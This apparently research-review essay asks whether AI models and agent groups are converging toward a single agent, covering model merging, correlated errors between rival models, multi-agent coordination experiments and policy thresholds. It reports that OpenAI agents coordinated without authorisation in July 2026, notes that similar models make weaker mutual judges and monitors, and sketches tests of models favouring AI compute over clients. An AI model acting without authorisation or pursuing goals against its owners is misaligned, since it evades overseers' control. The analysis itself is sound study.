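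Counting the organisations that train large models from scratch and release them is more informative than counting downloads. In the first seven months of 2026, these organisations included Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai in China, and Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI in the United States, according to 华尔街见闻. Seven developers in two countries, with different sources of money, are a real obstacle to a monopoly on capability. If the number fell to one or two, the field would be far less plural, even if downloads were still rising.

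## Are separately built models becoming one model?

Seven organisations that train and release their own models are independent sources of AI only if their models differ. Rival developers' models could literally become one if somebody combined their parameters, or effectively become one if they came to behave alike. Combining parameters works mainly for models with a common ancestor, so it reveals little about rivals. Researchers have found similar behaviour across rival developers' models, but how much similarity they find depends heavily on the baseline they use.

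### How merging works

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, so the simplest merge averages two lists position by position:

merged = *λ* × model A + (1 − *λ*) × model B

Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on model A. Another method, task arithmetic, starts from a base model that both descend from. Developers fine-tune a base model by training it further on specialised data. Task arithmetic takes the difference between each fine-tuned model and the base, and adds these differences to the base:

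merged = base + *λ*₁ × (A − base) + *λ*₂ × (B − base)

Suppose a base model has only two parameters, (1.0, 2.0). Training one copy on Japanese text changes them to (1.4, 2.0), and training another on mathematics changes them to (1.0, 1.5). Averaging the two copies equally gives (1.2, 1.75), which keeps only half of each change. Task arithmetic with both weights at 1 gives (1.4, 1.5), which keeps both changes in full. Ideally, the merged model would have both skills without any further training.

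Merging works less well when the changes clash. If mathematical training had also lowered the first parameter to 0.6, its change of −0.4 would cancel the Japanese model's +0.4. TIES-Merging reduces such clashes by dropping the smallest changes, picking the dominant direction for each parameter and averaging only the changes in that direction. DARE, often used alongside it, deletes changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes nine in ten, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten.

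### Why merging joins relatives

Averaging two models' parameters position by position makes sense only if the models have the same architecture and each position has the same function in both. Models trained from different random starting parameters can arrange the same abilities differently. For example, a tiny model might add up the outputs of two units, each of which switches on when the input passes a threshold. A model with thresholds (1, 3) behaves just like one with thresholds (3, 1), but a model with their average, (2, 2), behaves differently. Models fine-tuned from one base largely avoid this problem because their parameters began in the same arrangement.

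Choosing the weights for a merge used to depend on intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated the choice with an evolutionary algorithm. It tries many sets of weights and generates new ones from those that score best. They merged a Japanese-language model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral-7B. The algorithm ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. The final test used 250 other problems and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

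| Model | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 |
| First mathematics model (WizardMath) | 18.4 |
| Second mathematics model (Abel) | 30.0 |
| Merge of all three, DARE and TIES without the search | 35.2 |
| Best single model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Merge of all three, with the search | 52.0 |
| Searched merge combined with layers of the Japanese model | 55.2 |
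| GPT-4 | 78.8 |

The merged model easily beat its parent models, partly because the mathematics models were poor at Japanese. This is good evidence that merging can combine two skills, and weaker evidence that it can create new ones.

The last 3 points came from stacking layers instead of averaging parameters. The text passes through some layers of one model and then some of another, with the parameters unchanged. Stacking doesn't require a common ancestor, but each layer was trained on inputs in the form its own model produces. When Akiba and colleagues removed the rescaling between layers, performance fell by more than 20%. A stack built without the search scored zero. All the models in these experiments descended from Mistral-7B, so the result doesn't show that stacking would work for unrelated models.

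Work reported in 2026 improves the weights and reduces the computation needed for the search. *Model Merging* (2026) describes Fisher-weighted merging, which gives more weight, for each parameter, to the model whose performance depends on it most. It also reports that repeated testing accounts for most of the computation in evolutionary search. Akiba and colleagues' 1,000 trials required over a million answers. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which weights to try, finds competitive merges with far fewer tests. These methods still average matching parameters, so they need related models.

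OpenAI and Anthropic keep their parameters private and train their models separately. Averaging those parameters would require both companies' cooperation and would probably fail anyway. Two companies that had both built on Alibaba's Qwen could merge their models much more easily, but the merge would be weaker evidence of convergence because they already shared a supplier. An agreement between two frontier developers to train their next models from a common base would be a much more important sign of convergence than any merge of open-weight models.

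A merge also leaves the parent models intact and adds one more model to the population, whereas in a biological transition the parts lose the ability to reproduce alone.

### Model families on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced their family trees using the parent models that uploaders had recorded. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Some lineages reached nearly 40 generations.

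They found 191,072 parent–child links from fine-tuning and about 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 0.66% chance of sharing a parent. The chance would be the same if the models were split evenly among roughly 150 parents, which is the effective number of parents.

That is far less concentrated than the South Korean sample, in which the effective number of model families was below four. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies count. Laufer and colleagues calculate their sibling figure from direct parents, which may share an ancestor, and they treat each size of Qwen as a separate base model. Counting by original developer would give a much smaller number than 150.

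People mostly use base models or models derived directly from them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models two or more steps removed from a base model.

Models change quickly from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases and the task in 23%. Most changes were toward more permissive licences, English-only support and shorter documentation. As a result, siblings usually resembled each other more than either resembled its parent. But this comparison uses the descriptions attached to the models rather than their parameters or behaviour, so it suggests that developers adapt models to similar demands but can't show whether the models share goals.

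Merging was much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. If it became common, Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on the site could be connected in one family network. Even then, shared ancestry would not necessarily make the models act together.

### How distillation makes rivals alike

Distillation can make models more alike without combining their parameters. A developer trains a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's answers, so the two can have different architectures and belong to rival developers. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes and habits of phrasing unless its developer filters them out.

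Developers can also train on each other's outputs by accident, because the web text they collect increasingly includes text written by AI. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which training on AI-written text reduced the variety of a model's answers. However, it reports that researchers have most consistently blamed this loss of variety on post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If rival developers reward the same kinds of answers, their models could grow alike even without training on each other's outputs.

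There may be a limit to how far models converge by learning from each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the smaller models', so the benefit of learning from another model may shrink as the two become alike.

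### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the questions. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options each, both are right on 855, both are wrong on 55 and only one is right on the other 90. The observed agreement is 0.91. Agreement beyond chance is the excess over 0.82, as a share of the largest possible excess:

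(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they are always right and wrong together.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A stricter measure uses only the 55 questions that both models missed. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among those at random would give the same wrong answer on about 18 questions. If the models give the same wrong answer on 33, they match on 60% of the questions, compared with 33% by chance.

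Goel and colleagues combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement. Observed agreement is then 0.888, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and agreement beyond chance is 0.40. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option, to distinguish a confident mistake from a near tie.

Random guessing is often too low a baseline for agreement between models. Many people who have never met would say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because that mistake is tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any finding of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes.

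### Do rivals make the same mistakes?

Almost all pairs of models share wrong answers more often than they would by guessing randomly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

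In the 71-model comparison, accuracy predicted shared mistakes better than having the same developer did. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added 2.2 points. In the larger comparison, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 6.6, and having the same base architecture added 7.6.

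Goel and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone could explain this pattern. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare models from different developers within each group. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Because each comparison was between models from different developers, copying within a company can't explain the result, but distillation between companies could.

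*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among models acting as judges, which choose the better of two answers. The errors of frontier judges from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. On this test, then, a frontier model from another developer was no more independent a check than a second model from the same developer. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each item barely changed the correlation between frontier judges.

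Faulty answer keys could explain some of these shared mistakes. If a question's key is wrong, two perfect models would give the same correct answer, and the test would count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared confident wrong answers on difficult science questions, and listed flawed questions among the possible causes. But it used only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

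Shared errors mean that consulting several models yields fewer independent opinions than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent forecasters is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

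which gives about 1.2 for these three models. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth about 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so this is only a rough comparison. An event that surprises everyone also pushes all their errors in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

Voting among models doesn't necessarily correct their shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

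### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the embeddings. A similarity score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose average similarity was 0.81, used some identical phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

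These scores are less striking against a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas are quite different. For example, an answer comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief still share a topic, a length and a tone. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported. Scores that high were therefore still two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data as in the baseline. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it doesn't show how much excess similarity there is between rival models.

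There is also no good human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers to a few prompts but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Simple instructions also made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. This suggests that part of the similarity is a default that users can change, and is therefore weak evidence of a shared goal.

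### What would show a shared goal

Shared values are one of Bostrom's routes to a singleton, but these studies show shared mistakes and habits, which don't rule out rivalry. Even two copies of the same model can compete if their owners give them opposing instructions.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its experiments compared models' choices on 12 topics when they simply picked an answer, when they had a reason to match another model and when they had a reason to differ. Different models picked the same answer much more often than people, who matched 14% of the time. When the models had a reason to differ, agreement fell for all but one pair, but the pairs that were most alike at the start still agreed more than the others. Similarity may therefore make it harder for rivals to act independently, even when they have a reason to.

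Similar models can also produce the effects of a single decision-maker without sharing any goal. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have gotten none. The 20 firms excluded as many people as five or six independent firms would have. Some overlap is reasonable, because all the firms used the same job description and some applicants were probably a poor fit for it.

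Similarity can also make rival models less effective at checking each other. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A developer that used a rival's model to audit its own might therefore miss faults that both models share.

Evidence of convergence would be stronger if models from several developers shared a goal and kept pursuing it when it conflicted with their owners' instructions. For example, researchers could have models from three developers negotiate for rival clients, and give each model a chance to sacrifice its client's interests for an outcome that no client wanted, such as more computing power for AI systems. If all three models chose that outcome under many different wordings of the task, even when it cost their clients money, they would be putting a shared goal ahead of their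 owners' instructions.

The test would have to exclude refusals that developers train deliberately. Models from rival companies may all refuse to help anyone build a weapon, even when given conflicting instructions. Such refusals rule out certain actions but don't make the models work toward a common outcome.

These two kinds of evidence could differ greatly in strength. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the world is converging. She expects similar answers with 95% probability if it is converging and 90% if the balance is stable, so observing them raises her estimate only to 26%. If she expects a shared goal of this kind with 20% probability under convergence and 2% under a stable balance, finding one would raise her estimate from 25% to 77%, while a reliable test that found none would lower it to 21%.

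## Are groups of AI agents starting to act as one agent?

AI models can act together because they share a goal. A group can also act as a unit when none of its members has the group's goal, just as a company can pursue a strategy that few of its employees care about. AI agents now work in groups of thousands, so it matters whether such a group acts as many separate agents or more like a single agent.

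### From messages to a common goal

Agents communicate when they pass messages to each other. They coordinate when something steers their separate activities toward a result, for example by splitting up a task and checking progress. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction because many agents can exchange messages constantly and still duplicate each other's work. To act as one agent, a group must also have goals of its own and adapt its behaviour to pursue them.

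*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test: a group is a collective agent to the extent that treating it as a single rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does. The paper's simplest example is a common AI design with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions a "critic" rates highly, and the critic, which tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to maximise the reward, but together they behave as if they do.

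The test can also measure the degree to which a group acts as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They then compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from predicting no change.

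| How citizens decide | Error, countries as agents | Error, predicting no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Whether a country behaved like an agent depended on the rule that combined its citizens' choices. The same could be true of AI, so a thousand copies of one model might act as separate agents under one arrangement and nearly as a single agent under another. But the simulation was deliberately simple, and the poor result in the last row may partly reflect how hard it was to fit the prediction model to random decisions.

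The test also needs a safeguard, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues call a group's agency non-trivial only if the group changes its behaviour in some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot meet this requirement if each member follows a fixed policy regardless of what the others do. A group of scripted agents, of any size, is therefore a poor candidate for a collective agent.

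### Fleets, mixed teams and markets

Biologists require more than goal-directed behaviour before they recognise a group as a new individual. The table applies their criteria to three kinds of AI group. Its entries are inferred from how these groups currently work.

| Criterion | Fleet of copies of one model | Mixed team from several developers | Market of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reproductive fate | Partial: all copies stop if the developer retires the model, but each can run alone | No: each model carries on if the team breaks up | No: one agent's failure can be another's gain |
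| Selection on the whole | Weak: the developer mostly updates one fleet | Weak, unless firms copy successful teams as units | Very weak: competition selects among the members |
| Division of labour | Yes, but new instructions can reverse it | Yes, and the models may have different strengths | Extensive, but buyers can switch suppliers |
| Control of conflict | The developer can stop or retrain any copy | Depends on agreements between owners | Contracts, law and reputation limit conflict but don't end it |

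The fleet is closest to being an individual, and the market is furthest from it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives combine, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners do. A fleet resembles the related cells of an animal body. Its members' interests should mostly align, but it doesn't reproduce as a group, because developers improve it by retraining it. A mixed team resembles the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell, whose interests had to align before they could combine into one individual.

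A mixed team could come closer to being an individual if firms began to copy whole teams. Schönfeldt thinks AI agents could soon make this easy. A successful combination of agents from Anthropic and Google might then spread as a unit, with their shared records. Either developer could still break up the team by withdrawing its model.

### Information that no member has

Another sign of an integrated group is that its members jointly know something that none of them knows alone, which information theorists call synergy. Suppose two agents each see the result of a different coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Their task is to say whether the two results differ, an operation known as exclusive or (XOR).

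| First agent sees | Second agent sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (same) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (different) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (different) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (same) |

An agent that sees a 0 still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, and the same is true if it sees a 1. By itself, neither agent has any information about the answer. Together they know it exactly, which amounts to one bit of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide a pair's information into four parts:

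total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

For XOR, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. If both agents saw the same coin and had to report it, either could do so alone, so the sum would be 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.

Identical copies that see identical things can therefore contribute only redundant information. Copies with different documents or roles can contribute more, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question how far groups built on one model can benefit from synergy. Synergy is also fragile. If either agent in the XOR example drops out, the other can only guess, whereas redundant information survives the loss of a member.

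The measure is hard to apply to large groups because calculating every part becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or trios. They also disagree about how to define redundancy in cases between these two extremes. A group can also have synergy without being an agent. The two agents with coins jointly know more than either does alone, but that doesn't give the pair a goal.

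### Does adding agents help?

A group that uses more computing power can easily beat a single agent, so a fair comparison must give both the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 configurations of nine models on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: one whose members had no contact, one with a central orchestrator, one whose members all talked to each other, and one with an orchestrator and some direct discussion. They kept the tools and prompts the same throughout and made each group share the reasoning rounds that a single agent could use alone. The table shows five of the six sets.

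| Task | Single agent's success | Groups' success relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 31.8% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office work | 62.9% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in a Minecraft-based game | 56.8% | 39% to 70% lower |

Across all six sets, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously. Financial analysis was easy to divide among agents. One could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In the planning game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the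 third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up budget that the group needed for reasoning.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds for newer models, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a group is worth using, unless people also give them harder tasks. The result does not establish a general rule, because the groups had at most four agents and the models were no newer than the GPT-5 generation. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to the data also explained only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out results.

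In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget differently, by counting the tokens that models spent on thinking. Their questions required several linked facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8% correctly on average, and the best of five kinds of group answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Groups had a clear advantage only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

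Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Agents write their messages from the material they have read, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. A single agent that makes full use of the same material would therefore gain nothing from working with other agents. Real models sometimes fail to make full use of their material. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the material with random words, agents working in sequence beat the single agent.

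The theorem is compatible with synergy because an agent that sees both coins needs no partner. For a group to know more than one agent could, something must keep any one agent from seeing all the information, such as its length or its owners' secrecy. Developers can often pool what their own agents know but usually can't pool it with rivals, so agents from different companies may have more to gain from combining what they know than copies in a single fleet do.

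Larger groups do not reliably do better either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew.

The most impressive result for a group comes from Anthropic. The Next Web reports that nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended research problem, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. They recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Without a comparison to one agent working for the same 800 hours, it is unclear how much working as a group helped.

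### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents can coordinate without communicating. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents are told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others chose or how many others there are. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot. When agents all react the same way, the total can swing above and below the target indefinitely, so the group needs members that react differently.

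Riedl ran 200 games with each of three prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first prompt gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation and a personality, and the third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. Pooled across games, the data showed signs of synergy with all three prompts. The agents' current choices, taken three at a time, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. This suggests that the groups given that prompt had settled into a stable pattern.

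Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both were more likely to succeed. This makes sense, because members must work toward the same target without all making the same move. In earlier trials with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were roughly 37% of those for a group of three.

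The evidence for synergy is also weaker than the pooled result suggests. On one of the main measures, only about 3.5% of individual games were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore depends on combining many games and on a second measure, and it all comes from a single task. Riedl doesn't claim that a group would beat one agent playing alone.

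The experiment shows that it may take little to make a collection of copies more coherent. An instruction to consider the others changed how the groups behaved. But Riedl supplied both the instruction and the target, so the groups had no goal of their own.

### Costs and turnover

Another useful measure is how willing a member is to sacrifice for the group, which researchers test with public goods games. Suppose four agents have 10 coins each and can put any number into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 16 coins. If one agent keeps its coins while the other three contribute all of theirs, it ends with 22 and they end with 12 each. Each contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the agent that gave it up.

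*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that models trained to reason step by step tend to free-ride in public goods games, whereas a group acting as one agent would contribute everything. This is some evidence that more capable agents won't merge into groups by default, though a different prompt might change the result.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports preliminary simulations of agents sharing a renewable resource, in which most populations collapsed by about the fiftieth round. Altruistic populations did better when the resource grew back slowly, while mixed populations did better when it was plentiful. The researchers instructed the agents to be altruistic or selfish, so the altruists' restraint isn't evidence of loyalty to a group.

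If a goal belongs to the group, it should also survive when members are replaced. Companies often pass this test, since a firm can keep its strategy after its whole staff has changed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's view that suitably organised firms, courts and states really are agents.

The closest research on AI agents concerns shared conventions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a convention spread through a whole population although agents interacted only locally. In one case, agents developed norms for punishing those who failed to punish rule-breakers. This is a small-scale version of the self-enforcing code in one of Bostrom's routes to a singleton.

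Full agreement is less common than these examples suggest. In the simulations in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), half of the populations had narrowed to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had settled on one by round 400. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a real norm depends on what agents expect of each other, which most studies don't measure. Agents might behave alike just because their training was similar.

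To help separate these explanations, researchers could let a group form a practice, then replace its members one at a time with agents from another developer, without telling the newcomers about the practice. If the practice continued after the last original member had left, and newcomers working alone did not show it, it would belong to the group. If it faded as the original members left, it would have depended on them.

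### Thirty thousand agents and a common language

AI agents now work in far larger numbers than in any of these experiments. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is 720,000 agent-hours a day, equal to the hours of 90,000 people working eight-hour days.

The number of agents is a poor measure of coordination. Thirty thousand agents might be working on one large project or on thousands of unrelated tasks for different employees. Better measures would be the share of agents whose work depends on other agents' results, and how much of that work would stop if the connections between agents failed.

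Agents from different developers can increasingly work together because they share protocols, which are rules for exchanging requests and data. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI later adopted it. Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025, which lets an agent find another company's agent, learn what it can do and give it a task.

A forecaster should expect common protocols in both a stable multipolar world and a converging one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. In a multipolar world, they make it cheaper to deal with a rival's agent than to buy the rival, and they let small developers find customers without building everything themselves. In a converging world, the same connections could let agents form a bloc.

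The content of the rules is more informative. A protocol that specifies only the format of a request leaves agents free to bargain, refuse or compete, unlike a self-enforcing code that requires them to shun outsiders. It would also matter whether a developer could leave without losing most of its business, and whether one company could change the rules for everyone.

### Inside one fleet or across several

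Coordination among AI agents can point toward one agent or toward several, depending on whose agents are coordinating. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents learned to work together twice as well, Anthropic would become a stronger pole, much as if it had hired more researchers. The number of poles would stay the same unless its advantage grew large enough for it to defeat or absorb the others. Better coordination within a fleet is therefore evidence about the size of a lead, and it points toward one agent only if rivals can't match it.

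This reasoning assumes the developer directs its fleet. In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI coordinated without authorisation, while a sizeable minority did not join. A developer gains less from a fleet it can't reliably direct, and agents that are divided over what to do are not yet a single agent.

Agents from different developers could also coordinate in some ways and remain separate poles. Two rival sellers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high, which would harm customers but benefit both sellers. Either seller could end this cartel by giving its agent new instructions.

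If agents from different developers kept coordinating against their instructions, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence, but there appears to be no public demonstration of this. In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Riedl, each group of agents ran on a single model and pursued a goal that the researchers had set. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against convergence, because few researchers have looked for one and no single developer has records of what all the agents did.

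How long the coordination lasts would matter as much as its scale. Agents from three companies might act together once because they misread an instruction in the same way. A shared misunderstanding would be a much less plausible explanation if they resumed the same joint project after all three companies had updated their models and told them to stop.

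## How should strategy change as the signals change?

Proof that agents from rival developers kept resuming a joint project would change many forecasts. But a plan should change only if the new forecast crosses a decision threshold, the probability at which another plan becomes better than the current one.

Suppose a government agency can prepare for one dominant AI system by building up the legal powers and technical staff to control it. It can prepare for many systems with competition law, liability rules and treaties. Or it can hedge by doing some of both. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, and the last four columns show each plan's average payoff at different probabilities of convergence.

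| Plan | Payoff if convergence happens | Payoff if not | At 25% | At 33% | At 45% | At 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one | 10 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.60 | **7.33** |
| For many | 3 | 8 | **6.75** | **6.33** | 5.75 | 4.67 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | **6.00** | 6.00 |

If *p* is the probability of convergence, the plan for one is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. The plan for many is worth 3*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 5*p*. The plan for many is therefore best when *p* is below 40%, the hedge when *p* is between 40% and 50%, and the plan for one when *p* is above 50%.

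In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a rise in the leader's share of compute moved a forecaster from 25% to 33%, so she should keep the plan for many. Three years of a widening lead moved her to 67%, so she should switch to the plan for one. Starting from 25%, she needs a likelihood ratio above 2 for the hedge to be worth choosing, and above 3 for the plan for one. Most of the readings from 2026 have ratios well below 2.

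The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so two people with the same forecast can reasonably choose different plans. If the hedge's payoff were 5.5 instead of 6, it would never be the best choice, and the agency should switch directly from the plan for many agents to the plan for one when the probability of one agent reaches about 46%.

### Waiting, and choices that nobody can undo

The agency could wait for better evidence before committing. The forecaster thinks there is an 11% chance that she will see the lead widen for three years. If she does, switching gains her 2.67 points, so the option to wait is worth about 0.3 points on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if three years of delay loses her less than that. A reading of the leader's compute share alone has no value to her, because she would keep the plan for many whatever the reading was.

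Waiting is most valuable before a choice that is hard to undo. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, and an authority with power over every AI developer might be very hard to dissolve.

The outcome may also be permanent, which is a reason to prepare earlier. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts a concentration of power as extreme only if nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how AI could make power this hard to contest or reverse. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies, and a single global power would have no foreign rivals to fear.

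If nobody could correct the agency's mistake, the plan for many might be worth 0 under convergence instead of 3. Its expected value would then be 8 − 8*p*, and the hedge would be better at any probability of convergence above 25%. The rise from 25% to 33%, which didn't change the plan before, would now be enough to switch to the hedge.

### Old data and slow plans

A plan can also come too late because the data are old. Epoch AI published its estimates of developers' compute use for December 2025 on 9 September 2026, more than eight months later. By then OpenAI had committed to roughly tripling its compute budget for 2026, and SpaceX was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. If the next yearly estimates take as long to publish, the December 2025 figures will be 20 months old when the new ones replace them.

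The delays add up. Suppose the agency will act if the largest developer has twice the compute of the second largest in two consecutive yearly estimates, and its plan takes 18 months to put into effect. If the ratio reaches 2 at the end of 2026, the second estimate is for the end of 2027 and appears in September 2028, so the plan takes effect in March 2030. If the leader's compute quadruples every year while the runner-up's triples, the ratio will be about 5 by then.

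To have the plan in place before the ratio reaches 3, the agency would need to start when the ratio is about 1.2. But Epoch AI's estimates already put the top two developers a factor of 1.1 apart, with wide margins of error, so a trigger at 1.2 could easily go off by mistake.

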